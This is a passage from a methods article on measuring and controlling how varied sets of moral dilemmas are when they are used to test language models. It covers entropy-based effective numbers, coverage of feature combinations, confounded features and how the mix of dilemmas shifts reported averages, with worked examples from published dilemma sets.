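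The effective number is one of the Hill numbers, a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to rare levels. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes the family. Order 0 counts every level present, even one that appears in a single dilemma, and equals 4 for the stakes example. Order 1 is exp(H). Order 2 is 1 ÷ Σpᵢ², which equals 1.87 here, and mostly reflects the common levels. Order 1 is a sensible default, but no Hill number shows which level is rare, so the shares should always appear beside it.

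### Levels that are close together

Entropy treats all levels as equally different. A set split between serious and fatal harm has two effective levels, and so does a set split between no harm and fatal harm, though the second covers a much wider range. Rao's quadratic entropy, which according to *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) dates from 1982 and was meant for biological populations, takes the distance between levels into account:

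Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between levels i and j, so Q is the average distance between two dilemmas picked at random (with the possibility of picking the same one twice). If each step from none to minor to serious to fatal counts as a third, the results are:

| Stakes in the set | Effective levels | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| half serious, half fatal | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| 70% serious, 20% fatal, 7% minor, 3% none | 2.37 | 0.19 |
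| a quarter at each level | 4.00 | 0.42 |
| half none, half fatal | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The last row shows the problem with maximizing Q. A set with nothing between harmless and fatal scores higher than one that uses all four levels evenly. Q is useful for detecting levels that are bunched together, but only alongside the effective number.

Someone also has to choose the distances, and the experiments on stakes don't show that the steps are equal. If the step from serious to fatal counted as much as the other two steps combined, Q for the 70% set would rise from 0.19 to 0.22. For features without an order, such as intention, every distance can be 1. Q is then the chance that two random dilemmas differ on that feature, and it adds little to the effective number.

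### Features that vary together

Suppose half the decision-makers in a set are professionals dealing with strangers and the other half are private individuals dealing with relatives. Role and relationship are each split evenly, so each has two effective levels. If they varied independently, the set would contain four equally common combinations, but it contains only two, so the effective number of combinations is 2. As a result, nobody can use the set to separate the effect of role from the effect of relationship.

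Mutual information measures how far two features overlap:

I = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H(X, Y) is the entropy of the combinations. In the example, all three entropies are ln 2, so I is 0.693. Independent features would give 4 effective combinations, and the example has fewer by a factor of exp(I), which is 2. If role and relationship matched in this way in only 80% of dilemmas, there would be 3.30 effective combinations and I would be 0.193.

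Cramér's V expresses the same kind of overlap on a scale from 0 to 1:

V = √(χ² ÷ (N × (k − 1)))

N is the number of dilemmas, k is the number of levels in the feature with fewer levels, and χ² measures how far the counts differ from what we would expect if the features were unrelated. V is 1 when role and relationship always match and 0.6 when they match 80% of the time. V is the more convenient of the two measures for comparing pairs of features with different numbers of levels.

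The two options in a dilemma need the same check. If every dilemma in a set pits a fatal harm against a minor one, a count of all options together gives half fatal and half minor, or two effective levels of stakes, even though every dilemma has the same pairing. A table of one option's stakes against the other's would show this repetition.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of possible levels, or combinations of levels, that appear at least once. The idea comes from software testing, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies it to datasets. With eight features of three levels each, the numbers to cover are:

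| | Calculation | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single levels | 8 × 3 | 24 |
| Pairs of levels | 28 pairs of features × 9 | 252 |
| Triples of levels | 56 triples of features × 27 | 1,512 |
| Full profiles | 3⁸ | 6,561 |

A thousand dilemmas can't cover more than 15% of the full profiles. Pairs are much easier, because each dilemma contains 28 of them.

Only combinations that can occur should count. If we sort the number affected into the four ratio levels suggested earlier, the codebook's nine labels give 320 pairs of levels. One pair is impossible because a fatal harm is never repairable. Another 17 are impossible because an option that harms nobody has no victim for labels such as relationship or agency to describe, which leaves 302 pairs.

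Coverage also has to be calculated on the final set, because filtering can remove combinations. The 196 dilemmas that Naphade and colleagues kept cover at most 26% of their 750 original combinations. If models agree more about strangers than about relatives, keeping only the dilemmas they disagree on would remove mostly dilemmas about strangers.

A small set of dilemmas can cover every pair of levels if it follows an orthogonal array, a table in which every pair of levels from different features appears equally often. Angelopoulos, Evangelaras and Koukouvinos (2009) studied arrays of 27 rows for 3 to 13 three-level features in *Model identification using 27 runs three level orthogonal arrays*. With eight features and one dilemma per row, each level appears nine times and each of the 252 pairs three times, although the set contains only 0.4% of the possible profiles.

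Covering arrays relax the requirement from "equally often" to "at least once", so they can need even fewer rows. *Imperative Interference* (2026) used one to test how 22 blocks of a system prompt interact when some are removed. Testing every combination of blocks would have taken over four million versions of the prompt.

A set of dilemmas can contain every pair of feature levels and still mislead. In the four dilemmas below, each pair of levels from any two of the three features appears exactly once. The ratings are Greene and colleagues' averages for each combination of force and intention.

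| Force | Intention | Victim | Acceptability (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bodily force | means | family | 2.92 |
| bodily force | side effect | stranger | 4.53 |
| no bodily force | means | stranger | 3.58 |
| no bodily force | side effect | family | 4.25 |

Even if the victim's relationship had no effect on people's ratings, the two family dilemmas would average 0.47 points lower than the two stranger dilemmas, because one of the family dilemmas combines force with harm as a means. A researcher would see an effect of family that doesn't exist. Cramér's V wouldn't reveal the problem, since it is 0 for all three pairs of features. The set lacks half of the eight triples, such as bodily force used on a stranger as a means.

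The 27-row array has the same weakness. It contains 27 × 56 = 1,512 triples, as many as there are to cover, but with eight features some triples must repeat, so others are missing.

One solution is to merge features already known to interact. *M³-Test* (2026) points out that the guarantee from two-way coverage depends on how testers define the factors. If force and intention became one feature with four levels, pairing each of those levels with each level of relationship would require all eight combinations of force, intention and relationship.

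It's unclear how often three-way combinations matter in moral judgment. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two parameters cause most software failures, but that some failures require a combination of as many as six. Nobody has established a similar rule for dilemmas. Christensen and colleagues found interactions in five of their six pairs of factors, so covering all pairs is a reasonable minimum, with triples added where there is a specific reason.

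Coverage also doesn't measure how many dilemmas contain each pair. One dilemma is enough to cover a pair but far too few to estimate its effect, so researchers should also count the pairs that appear in at least, say, 20 dilemmas.

### Small samples

If researchers label every dilemma in a set, its effective numbers describe that set exactly, apart from labelling errors. Researchers need to correct the numbers only if they label a sample of the set, or want to estimate how varied the model's output would be if it wrote more dilemmas.

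A sample tends to miss rare levels, so its entropy is usually too low. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives an average shortfall of about (K − 1) ÷ 2N for K levels and N items. The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back, taking K as the number of levels that appear in the sample. For the stakes example with 100 dilemmas, the correction makes little difference, adding 0.015 to H and raising the effective number from 2.37 to 2.41.

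Entropy is harder to estimate for full profiles because there are so many of them. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026), a method for judging artificial test data, measures diversity by the entropy of whole combinations of attributes. This works when there are two attributes, such as the city and type of attraction in a travel request. But if a model wrote dilemmas with all 6,561 profiles equally likely, the true effective number would be 6,561, while a sample of 1,000 would typically give about 900. The Miller–Madow correction would raise this only to about 1,400.

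More elaborate corrections can fail in ways that are harder to notice. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared several corrections on an information measure that can't be negative. With the sparsest data, Miller–Madow gave an average of −2.46 bits, an obvious error. Three other methods gave believable values, but these, like the uncorrected estimate, were within 0.07 bits of the maximum. For full profiles, it is better to report how many different profiles appear and how common the most frequent one is. To compare sets of different sizes, researchers can repeatedly draw the same number of dilemmas from each and average the results.

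Mutual information and Cramér's V err in the opposite direction and come out too high in small samples. In a sample of 50 dilemmas, two unrelated features with four levels each would have a V of about 0.24 by chance, compared with about 0.05 in a sample of 1,000. Shuffling one feature's labels many times and recalculating V each time shows how large a value chance can produce. Even a chance association makes the two features harder to separate in a finished set.

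### Dilemmas that don't state a feature

Treating "not stated" as an ordinary level makes a set score as more varied when its dilemmas leave information out. Suppose the stakes are minor in 20% of dilemmas, serious in 20% and not stated in 60%. With "not stated" as a third level, the effective number is 2.59. Excluding the "not stated" dilemmas gives 2.00, which describes only the 40% of the set where the stakes are stated. The second figure is better, provided that the 60% is reported with it.

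Missing labels are a bigger problem when features are combined. If each of nine labels is missing from 10% of dilemmas, independently of the others, only 39% of dilemmas have all nine.

Missing labels can still be informative. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, the researchers removed Reddit comments that asked for more information, because these contained no verdict to count. But when they sorted their participants' written explanations, they kept a category for responses that explained nothing (8% of the total), partly to see whether it was more common in some experimental conditions. Similarly, it is useful to know if a set states role obligations in nearly all its hospital dilemmas but hardly any of its family ones. So the effective number should exclude "not stated", and a separate check should show which dilemmas lack the label.

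### Distance from a target

An even split isn't always the aim. If a researcher wants mostly minor harms, a set with mostly serious ones could have exactly the intended effective number and still be wrong. The total variation distance compares the actual shares, p, with the intended ones, q:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance (TV) is the share of dilemmas that would have to change level to match the target. For the stakes example and an even target, TV is 0.45, so 45% of the dilemmas would have to change. If the target were 70% minor, 20% serious, 7% fatal and 3% none, the set and the target would have the same effective number, 2.37, but TV would be 0.63. Wang and colleagues use the same distance to compare artificial datasets with real ones.

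### What to print

Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit justification of the need for diverse data. Zhao and colleagues recommend defining diversity concretely and naming the variables that matter for the dataset's purpose.

Some dilemma papers already partly report how varied their sets are. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) shows how its 307 dilemmas are distributed and acknowledges that some categories are much more common than others. But it sorts the 156 dilemmas about people by moral value and the 151 about AI agents by setting, so readers can't compare the two halves.

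A paper could report the features in a table like this one, for an invented set of 1,000 dilemmas. Each share is out of the dilemmas that state the feature, and the target is an even split.

| Feature | Shares (%) | Not stated | Effective levels | TV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stakes | none 3, minor 7, serious 70, fatal 20 | 2% | 2.37 of 4 | 0.45 |
| Reversibility | repairable 30, permanent 70 | 9% | 1.84 of 2 | 0.20 |
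| Number (ratio) | about equal 80, up to twice 10, several times 8, 100 times or more 2 | 12% | 1.99 of 4 | 0.55 |
| Relationship | stranger 60, acquaintance 30, friend 5, family 5 | 6% | 2.63 of 4 | 0.40 |
| Agency | lets it happen 25, causes it 74, bodily force 1 | 4% | 1.85 of 3 | 0.41 |
| Intention | side effect 95, means 5 | 5% | 1.22 of 2 | 0.45 |
| Role | requires 40, forbids 35, both ways 5, no duty 20 | 8% | 3.34 of 4 | 0.25 |
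| Harm | certain 15, possible 85 | 7% | 1.53 of 2 | 0.35 |
| Benefit | certain 10, possible 90 | 15% | 1.38 of 2 | 0.40 |

A few lines below the table could cover the combinations:

- **Pairs of levels:** 284 of 302 appear, 187 of them in at least 20 dilemmas.
- **Strongest associations:** stakes and reversibility (V = 0.39), relationship and role (V = 0.36).
- **Full profiles:** 331 different ones, the most common in 8% of dilemmas.

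### Why not a single score?

A single score for the whole table can hide a lack of variation in one feature. Dividing each effective number by its maximum and averaging the results gives the invented set a score of 0.69. Spreading the dilemmas evenly over the four relationships and removing every dilemma in which the harm is a means would raise the score to 0.71, but the set could no longer be used to test how a model responds to intention.

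Another problem with scores based on the text is that the ranking can depend on the formula. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, compared dilemmas extracted from four classic novels with dilemmas written by a model, using 25 from each source. They calculated two scores from text embeddings. The Vendi score is an effective number that allows for similarity between texts, and the effective rank estimates how many independent directions the embeddings spread over.

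| Embedding model | Vendi: novels | Vendi: model-written | Rank: novels | Rank: model-written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bge | 4.39 | 6.48 | 22.63 | 22.19 |
| unixcoder | 6.97 | 7.96 | 23.19 | 22.85 |
| gemini-embedding | 3.27 | 3.78 | 22.20 | 22.07 |

The model-written dilemmas are more diverse by the Vendi score and slightly less diverse by effective rank with every embedding model, though the differences in effective rank are small enough to be due to chance. The Vendi score for these dilemmas ranges from 3.78 to 7.96 depending on the embedding model, so a score of 6.48 reported on its own would be very little use to readers.

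A single score can also improve while the data get worse. Wang and colleagues took a set of travel requests, chose half of the attraction types, and removed 90% of the requests for those types, which lowered their overall diversity score from 0.72 to 0.48. Swapping keywords to restore those types raised the score to 0.65 but lowered the share of valid items from 100% to 82%. Some requests for "sporting attractions", for example, now led to a question about museums or concerts. Changing "a patient" to "her brother" throughout a set of hospital dilemmas could do similar damage if he was still treated like any other patient in the rest of each story.

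## What an uneven set of dilemmas cannot show

Whether an uneven set is a problem depends on the research question. In the invented set of 1,000 dilemmas above, only about ten involve bodily force. That matters a great deal for a study of force, but hardly at all for a study of whether a model ever helps a professional hide a mistake. An uneven set causes problems when the feature being studied never varies, has a level that few dilemmas include, or varies only alongside another feature. It also causes problems when a researcher reports an average without describing the mix of dilemmas behind it.

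### Features that never vary

If every dilemma has the same level of a feature, no statistical method can supply the missing comparison.

Every dilemma in the set by Christensen and colleagues is about killing one person to save several. They chose this because earlier sets had mixed killings with thefts and lies, and people may judge a lie more leniently if other dilemmas in the set involve killing. Keeping the stakes constant also prevents them from being confounded with force or intention.

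The drawback is that the results apply only to killing. Participants were less willing to use a death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, but the set can't show whether they would make the same distinction about a broken arm. Fränken and colleagues found only small effects of intention in stories about mild harms. Intention may matter less when less is at stake, but their stories differed from Christensen and colleagues' in too many other ways to settle this.

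Researchers also have less reason to hold stakes constant when they test language models. Each of Christensen and colleagues' participants read all 46 dilemmas, so reading one could affect how they judged the next. A researcher can start a new conversation with a model for each dilemma, so a dilemma about killing can't affect the model's answer to one about lying.

The set also covers only part of the range of two other properties. The killing always saves at least five people, so the ratio of people saved to people killed is never below five. Ryazanov and colleagues found a large change in judgment between ratios of about one and two, which a study using this set could not detect. The dilemmas are also all upsetting. When students rated them for emotional arousal on a scale from 1 to 7, the averages for the 16 combinations of features all fell between 5.58 and 6.24.

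Collections of real dilemmas can have the same problem. In MoralMoments, the Reddit collection behind *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, the person posting is affected in 134 of the 135 dilemmas, so the researchers left posters out when they compared affected groups. Their severity ratings cover the whole scale from 1 to 7, with a median of 4. But they had excluded potentially distressing topics such as death, so the top of the scale consists mostly of custody, illness and family breakdown. A collection can therefore use every level of a severity scale and still provide little or no evidence about fatal harm.

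### Rare levels

Suppose a model answers yes or no to 200 dilemmas, n₁ of them at one level of a feature and n₂ at the other, and says yes about half the time at both. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.25 ÷ n₁ + 0.25 ÷ n₂).

| Dilemmas at each level | Standard error | Evenly split set with the same precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 and 100 | 0.07 | 200 dilemmas |
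| 150 and 50 | 0.08 | 150 |
| 180 and 20 | 0.12 | 72 |
| 190 and 10 | 0.16 | 38 |
| 199 and 1 | 0.50 | 4 |

A moderate skew reduces precision only slightly: with 150 dilemmas at one level and 50 at the other, the standard error is about 15% larger than with an even split. With 190 and 10, a 95% interval extends about 32 percentage points either side of the estimate, compared with 14 for the even split. A researcher who found no difference between family and strangers in the second set could not rule out a difference of 30 points.

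Making the set larger helps little if the new dilemmas are like most of the old ones. Adding 1,800 more at the common level would reduce the standard error only from 0.162 to 0.159, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having just ten dilemmas at the rare level.

Findings about rare levels also tend to be exaggerated. In the 190-and-10 set, a difference has to be at least about 32 points to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 15 points, any significant result will be at least twice that size, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

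A comparison of family and friends in MoralMoments shows that a significant result can rest on little evidence. In that experiment, people judged a post, and most then saw how Reddit users had judged it before judging it again. The researchers counted a judgment as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident. Judgments weakened more often in dilemmas affecting family than in those affecting friends (p = .003).

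Family members are affected in 73% of the dilemmas and friends in 14%. Excluding dilemmas that affect both left 88 family dilemmas and nine friend dilemmas to compare. The median weakening rate was 9.7% for the family dilemmas and 6.5% for the friend dilemmas. Each dilemma had about 32 responses, so these rates amount to about three weakened judgments in the typical family dilemma and about two in the typical friend dilemma.

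The researchers also made 18 such comparisons without correcting for the number of tests. A simple correction would require p to be below about .003 (.05 ÷ 18), so even the stronger of their two significant results is borderline. They treat both results as exploratory and recommend repeating the comparison with more dilemmas, balanced across the groups.

### Features that vary together

Features can be confounded even in carefully made sets. *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (Moore, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes a set that Moore published with two other colleagues in 2008. It has 24 scenarios about killing one person to save others, each with a personal version, in which the harm is relatively direct, and an impersonal one. The two versions differ in length by at most two words. This improved on the set that Greene's team used in 2001,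 whose personal dilemmas were longer and more complex than its impersonal ones.

But matching the length didn't remove every confound. According to Christensen and colleagues, harm was a means in all of the personal dilemmas, while the impersonal ones included six with harm as a means and six with harm as a side effect. Those counts cover only 12 of the 24 impersonal versions.

If people cared only about intention, 40% might approve when the harm is a means and 60% when it is a side effect. If the harm were a means in all of the personal dilemmas and half of the impersonal ones, approval would average 40% for the personal dilemmas and 50% for the impersonal ones. A researcher would find that approval is ten percentage points lower for personal harm, even though nobody cares whether harm is personal.

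The researcher could avoid this mistake by comparing only the dilemmas in which the harm is a means. That would give a fair estimate of how much personal harm matters in those cases. But without comparing dilemmas in which the harm is a side effect, the researcher couldn't show whether the effect of personal harm depends on intention.

A regression that includes both features would produce an answer, but only by assuming that each has the same effect whatever the level of the other. The ratings that Greene, Cushman and colleagues compiled from 19 dilemmas show how wrong this can be. Personal force lowered the average by 0.66 points when the harm was a means. If it did the same when the harm was a side effect, the average for forceful side effects would be

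4.25 − 0.66 = 3.59.

The actual average was 4.53. In these dilemmas, force made no reliable difference to how much people objected, though the regression would have predicted that it makes them object more.

Christensen and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas to fill this gap. Their revised set contains all four combinations, though in unequal numbers because they worked from the older material.

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
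| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 16 | 7 |
| Impersonal | 12 | 11 |

The association is now weak (Cramér's V is 0.18), but it can still distort a comparison that ignores it. Personal dilemmas make up 57% of the dilemmas with harm as a means and 39% of those with harm as a side effect. Christensen and colleagues weighted each combination of features equally and found a difference of 0.31 points between means and side effects. Weighting each dilemma equally would give a difference of about 0.42, and the extra tenth of a point would come from personal force.

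In MoralMoments, severity and relationship vary together. No dilemma affecting strangers is rated above 5 for severity, while those affecting family range from the bottom of the scale to the top. Six of the ten dilemmas rated least severe affect strangers, including disputes over a place at a bar and a queue at a drive-through. Eight of the ten rated most severe affect family, and none affects a stranger.

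MoralMoments has no dilemmas that combine severe harm with strangers, even though the correlation between severity and the involvement of strangers is only −0.31. The first nurse story, in which a stranger may go permanently deaf, is an example of the missing combination. Anyone who used MoralMoments to compare a model's treatment of strangers and relatives would have to limit the comparison to less serious harms. Otherwise, a model that responds only to severity would appear to favor relatives.

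### When a few stories produce the effect

A combination that isn't empty may still contain too few dilemmas. Christensen and colleagues' seven personal dilemmas with harm as a side effect also differ in who benefits and whether the victim would have died anyway. These two differences divide the seven dilemmas among four combinations, so at least one combination contains only one dilemma.

Greene's team reported in 2001 that people took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, and interpreted this as a sign that approval requires overriding an emotional reaction. *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire, Langdon and colleagues, 2009) found that a small number of dilemmas produced this effect. The effect disappeared without the dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of people approved of the action.

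The removed cases were barely dilemmas. As Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, explains, they offered no compelling reason to cause the harm, so people rejected it quickly. A simple example shows how this misled the original analysis. Suppose 100 people answer ten dilemmas. In eight hard ones, half approve and half refuse, and everyone takes six seconds. In two easy ones, everyone refuses after four seconds. The approvals average six seconds, while the refusals average

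(400 × 6 + 200 × 4) ÷ 600 ≈ 5.3 seconds.

Within each hard dilemma, people took equally long to approve and to refuse. Refusing looks faster overall because everyone refused in the easy dilemmas, and did so quickly.

In the same reply to McGuire and colleagues, Greene endorsed item analyses, which test whether a result holds across dilemmas as well as across people. Moore and colleagues ran one on the 2008 set, treating each of the 48 versions as one observation. People approved of personal killings less often than impersonal ones (p = .02), so the difference didn't depend on one or two odd stories. Moore and colleagues didn't need the 5% rule, because each scenario appeared in both personal and impersonal versions. If hardly anyone approved of one version but many approved of the other, the change between them was the likely cause.

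An item analysis can't detect a confound that affects the whole set. The harm was a means in every personal dilemma of the 2008 set, so the difference Moore and colleagues found could be consistent across stories and still come partly from intention.

The same reasoning explains why asking a language model about the same dilemma many times is no substitute for having many dilemmas. Suppose a model's chance of saying yes averages 50% for a combination of features but varies between stories with a standard deviation of 20 points. With m stories and n answers to each, the standard error of its average is

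√(0.04 ÷ m + 0.21 ÷ (m × n)).

The first term comes from differences between stories, and the second from chance variation in the answers. With 300 answers in total, the standard error is about 0.12 for three stories with 100 answers each and 0.05 for 30 stories with ten answers each. Even a million answers to each of the three stories would leave the standard error at about 0.12.

The standard deviation of 20 points is an assumption, but large differences between stories are realistic. Cushman, Young and Hauser used six pairs of stories to compare acts with omissions, and the effect in one pair was more than six times as large as in another. A researcher who had written only the weakest pair would have concluded that the distinction hardly matters.

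### Averages that depend on the mix

Suppose a model chooses honesty over care in 80% of low-stakes dilemmas and 30% of high-stakes ones. If 90% of the set is high-stakes, the overall rate is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%.

A set with equal numbers of each gives 55%. A researcher using the first set would report that the model puts care before honesty, and one using the second would report the opposite, although the model behaves the same way in both. The conclusion reverses when the share of high-stakes dilemmas passes 60%.

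The mix of stakes can also change which of two models looks more honest. Suppose a second model chooses honesty in 50% of low-stakes dilemmas and 45% of high-stakes ones. It scores 45.5% on the first set, above the first model's 35%. On the balanced set it scores 47.5%, below the first model's 55%.

A result from MoralMoments depends on the mix in the same way. In the experiment's "Controversy" condition, people saw what share of Reddit users disagreed with them, and 15.9% of their judgments weakened. The rate was 27.3% when most Reddit users disagreed with the person and only 7.9% when most agreed. The researchers had deliberately chosen many divisive posts, and 41% of the judgments put people in the minority. If a different selection of posts had put them there only 20% of the time, the overall rate would have been

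0.2 × 27.3% + 0.8 × 7.9% ≈ 11.8%,

assuming that the two rates stayed the same. They might not, since people in the minority on a one-sided post learn that nearly everyone disagrees with them, and stronger disagreement was associated with more weakening.

Political scientists face this problem in conjoint experiments, which ask people to choose between profiles, such as two election candidates, whose attributes vary at random. Researchers usually report the average effect of one attribute across all combinations of the others. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai point out in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that this average depends on how common each combination is. They reviewed articles published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that in 88% of them, every level of every attribute was equally common. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for the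 choice of distribution.

De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people each chose between two candidates ten times. Being a woman made almost no difference to support for candidates for Congress (−0.09 percentage points). But because the experiment made the values of each attribute equally common, two-thirds of its Republican candidates were neutral or in favor of abortion rights, compared with only three of 296 actual Republican legislators. When the reanalysis weighted the profiles to match real members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats.

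The weights made little difference for presidential candidates, because the effect of gender depended little on the candidates' other attributes. In general, changing the mix of cases changes a feature's average effect only if that feature interacts with another whose distribution changes. The experiments on dilemmas found many such interactions. For example, if few dilemmas in a set involve a job that requires impartiality, the average effect of family will mostly describe cases where people are free to favor relatives.

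This work also shows that a balanced set is not necessarily more accurate. The 55% in the honesty example applies when half of all dilemmas are high-stakes. If only a tenth of the dilemmas people bring to a chatbot are high-stakes, the relevant figure is 75%.

Often nobody knows the real mix. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest calculating the result for several theoretically important mixes. For a study of party loyalty, they compared voters who see each fact about a candidate other than party 20% of the time with voters who see it 80% of the time. A researcher testing a language model could similarly report 35%, 55% and 75%, with the share of high-stakes dilemmas used to calculate each figure. Reporting the two separate rates, 80% and 30%, is even more useful, because readers can combine them in any proportion.

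### What an uneven set can still support

Even a very skewed set of dilemmas can show that a model sometimes behaves in a certain way. If a model agrees to falsify a patient's chart in one story about a nurse, and agrees again when the researcher repeats the question, this refutes the claim that it never falsifies records. But these answers can't be used to estimate how often the model does so in other situations.

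A skewed set can also give precise results about its common levels. With 190 high-stakes dilemmas, a researcher can estimate how often a model chooses honesty in dilemmas like those to within about seven percentage points. The estimate is sound if the researcher describes it as a result about high-stakes dilemmas. Similarly, a difference between two models tested on the same set is real for that mix of dilemmas, even if it would shrink or reverse for another mix.

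Researchers can estimate the effect of one feature even when the others never vary. For example, they could take 50 stories with the profile of the first nurse story and write a second version of each in which the person at risk is the decision-maker's brother. Comparing the versions would show how much the relationship matters when a professional's silence may leave someone with a permanent injury, but not how much it matters when a friend asks for a small favor.

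Researchers can sometimes correct a skewed average after the fact by weighting the levels differently. In the honesty example, a set with 20 low-stakes and 180 high-stakes dilemmas still gives a balanced estimate of 55%, if the researcher calculates the two rates separately and averages them. The standard error is

½ × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 180) ≈ 0.048,

compared with 0.030 for a set with 100 of each. De la Cuesta and colleagues likewise warn that adjusting for the mix during analysis gives less precise results than building it into the experiment.

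Weighting needs enough dilemmas at every level that one odd story doesn't dominate. If a set had a single low-stakes dilemma, the balanced estimate would give it as much influence as all the high-stakes ones together. MoralMoments contains no dilemmas about grave harms to strangers, so no choice of weights could make it show how people respond to such harms.

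## Building a set with the intended mix of features

Weighting can't fill a gap like the one in MoralMoments, so someone has to write the missing dilemmas. How many they should write at each level depends on what the set is for.

### Choosing a target

Equal shares are best for testing whether a feature changes a model's answers. They usually give the most precise comparison and, if the features also vary independently, allow their effects to be measured separately. De la Cuesta and colleagues quote advice from 2014 that experimenters should use equal shares unless they have a strong substantive reason to choose others.

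The shares have to be set for features, though, rather than for categories of dilemma. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow an explicit order of moral priorities. Its 90 dilemmas are divided into six categories of 15, such as "trolley", "medical" and "resource". Pushing a man off a footbridge, killing a patient for his organs and throwing someone out of a lifeboat fall into three different categories, but in each case someone directly kills one person to save five.

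A comparison within the trolley category is more informative than the even split. Singh and colleagues instructed ten models to put minimizing harm to humans first. All ten diverted the trolley in over 90% of runs, but nine of them didn't push the man off the footbridge in more than half of their runs. Diverting the trolley and pushing the man each kill one person to save five, so the difference can't be due to the number of lives at stake.

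Realistic shares are better for predicting behavior in use, such as how often a chatbot will advise people to keep a secret, but it is hard to find out what people ask chatbots. One possible guide is Reddit's advice forums, the source of the dilemmas in *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026). People who post there want to hear from many strangers, though, and they may take their dullest and most private questions to a chatbot instead.

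A survey might show that 10% of questions involve grave harm and 60% involve relatives, but not how often grave questions involve relatives. In that case, de la Cuesta and colleagues suggest drawing each feature independently at its own realistic share. This gives the right average effect for a feature as long as its effect doesn't depend on particular combinations of other features, and they provide a test of that assumption.

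A realistic set may also contain very few of the cases that worry people most. Suppose that 2% of questions involve a possible death, so a realistic set of 1,000 dilemmas has 20 of them. If a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of such cases, testing it once on each of the 20 has an 18% chance of revealing the problem. Testing it once on each of 200 such dilemmas raises the chance to 87%.

Including 200 would make deaths ten times too common, but the researcher can still estimate the realistic average by counting them at 2%. The effective sample size shows how much precision this costs. If qᵢ is the target share of level i and nᵢ is the number of dilemmas at that level, then

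effective sample = 1 ÷ Σ (qᵢ² ÷ nᵢ) = 1 ÷ (0.02² ÷ 200 + 0.98² ÷ 800) ≈ 832,

assuming that answers vary about equally at both levels. The average is as precise as one from 832 dilemmas in the realistic mix, which is a small price for ten times as many grave cases.

*INSURE-Dial* (2026) follows a similar plan with simulated calls about insurance coverage for drugs. The researchers made the simulated calls reach the later stages more often than real calls do, so they use the results mainly to rank systems and study their errors, not to estimate how often errors occur in practice.

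Researchers can also collect more answers from a model on some dilemmas than on others. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes scenarios with 75 versions each. The researchers ran 100 trials on each of the 25 versions that left the choice ambiguous and 20 on each of the other 50, where they expected the wording and the severity to make no difference.

### Writing from profiles

Asking a model for a thousand varied dilemmas is unlikely to produce the intended mix of features, because prompted models tend to repeat common patterns, a tendency *CircuitSynth* (2026) calls "coverage collapse". The alternative is to choose each dilemma's features in advance and put them in the prompt.

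Naphade and colleagues did this for IntrospectBench, which tests whether models can predict their own decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote one dilemma for each combination of four axes:

| Axis | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| Moral conflict | truth or harm, short or long term, justice or mercy, individual or community, loyalty or truth, autonomy or paternalism |
| Relationship | stranger, intimate, transactional, adversarial, vulnerable |
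| Setting | medical, corporate, civic, domestic, technological |
| Complication | probabilistic outcome, information asymmetry, irreversibility, chain reaction, resource scarcity |

This gives 6 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 750 dilemmas, with every level of an axis equally common. But no prompt specifies both "probabilistic outcome" and "irreversibility", because they are levels of the same axis. Gemini may have combined them anyway, for example by writing about a treatment with a 50% risk of death. The stored record would then list "probabilistic outcome" but not "irreversibility".

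The irreversibility level also contains more than one feature, because the alternative to the permanent choice is to wait for more information and risk a harmful delay. If models answered these dilemmas differently, the reason could be permanence, missing information or the delay.

The relationship axis mixes closeness with vulnerability. A dilemma about the decision-maker's own child fits both "intimate" (a spouse, sibling or child) and "vulnerable" (a child, an elderly person or a sick patient). The patient in the second nurse story also fits both, because he is the nurse's brother and is ill. A prompt for IntrospectBench would have to specify one fact or the other, and nobody could use the set to find out which affects a model more.

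Replacing the complication axis with two yes-or-no axes, permanence and uncertainty, would solve both problems without making the set much larger. The new set would have 6 × 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 600 dilemmas, 150 of them with both features. It would lose the other three complications, but a researcher could hold those constant or vary them in a smaller set.

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) controls the text more tightly. Its benchmark, the Moral Dilemma Simulation, presents 23 basic dilemmas in words and as pictures in the style of a sandbox game. The dilemmas vary in three yes-or-no features: whether the decision-maker uses personal force, whether the harm is a means, and whether the decision-maker benefits. Each dilemma has a version for each of the eight combinations. A program fills in a template for the chosen version,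 GPT-4.1-mini rewrites the text for fluency, and a configuration file records the level of every controlled variable.

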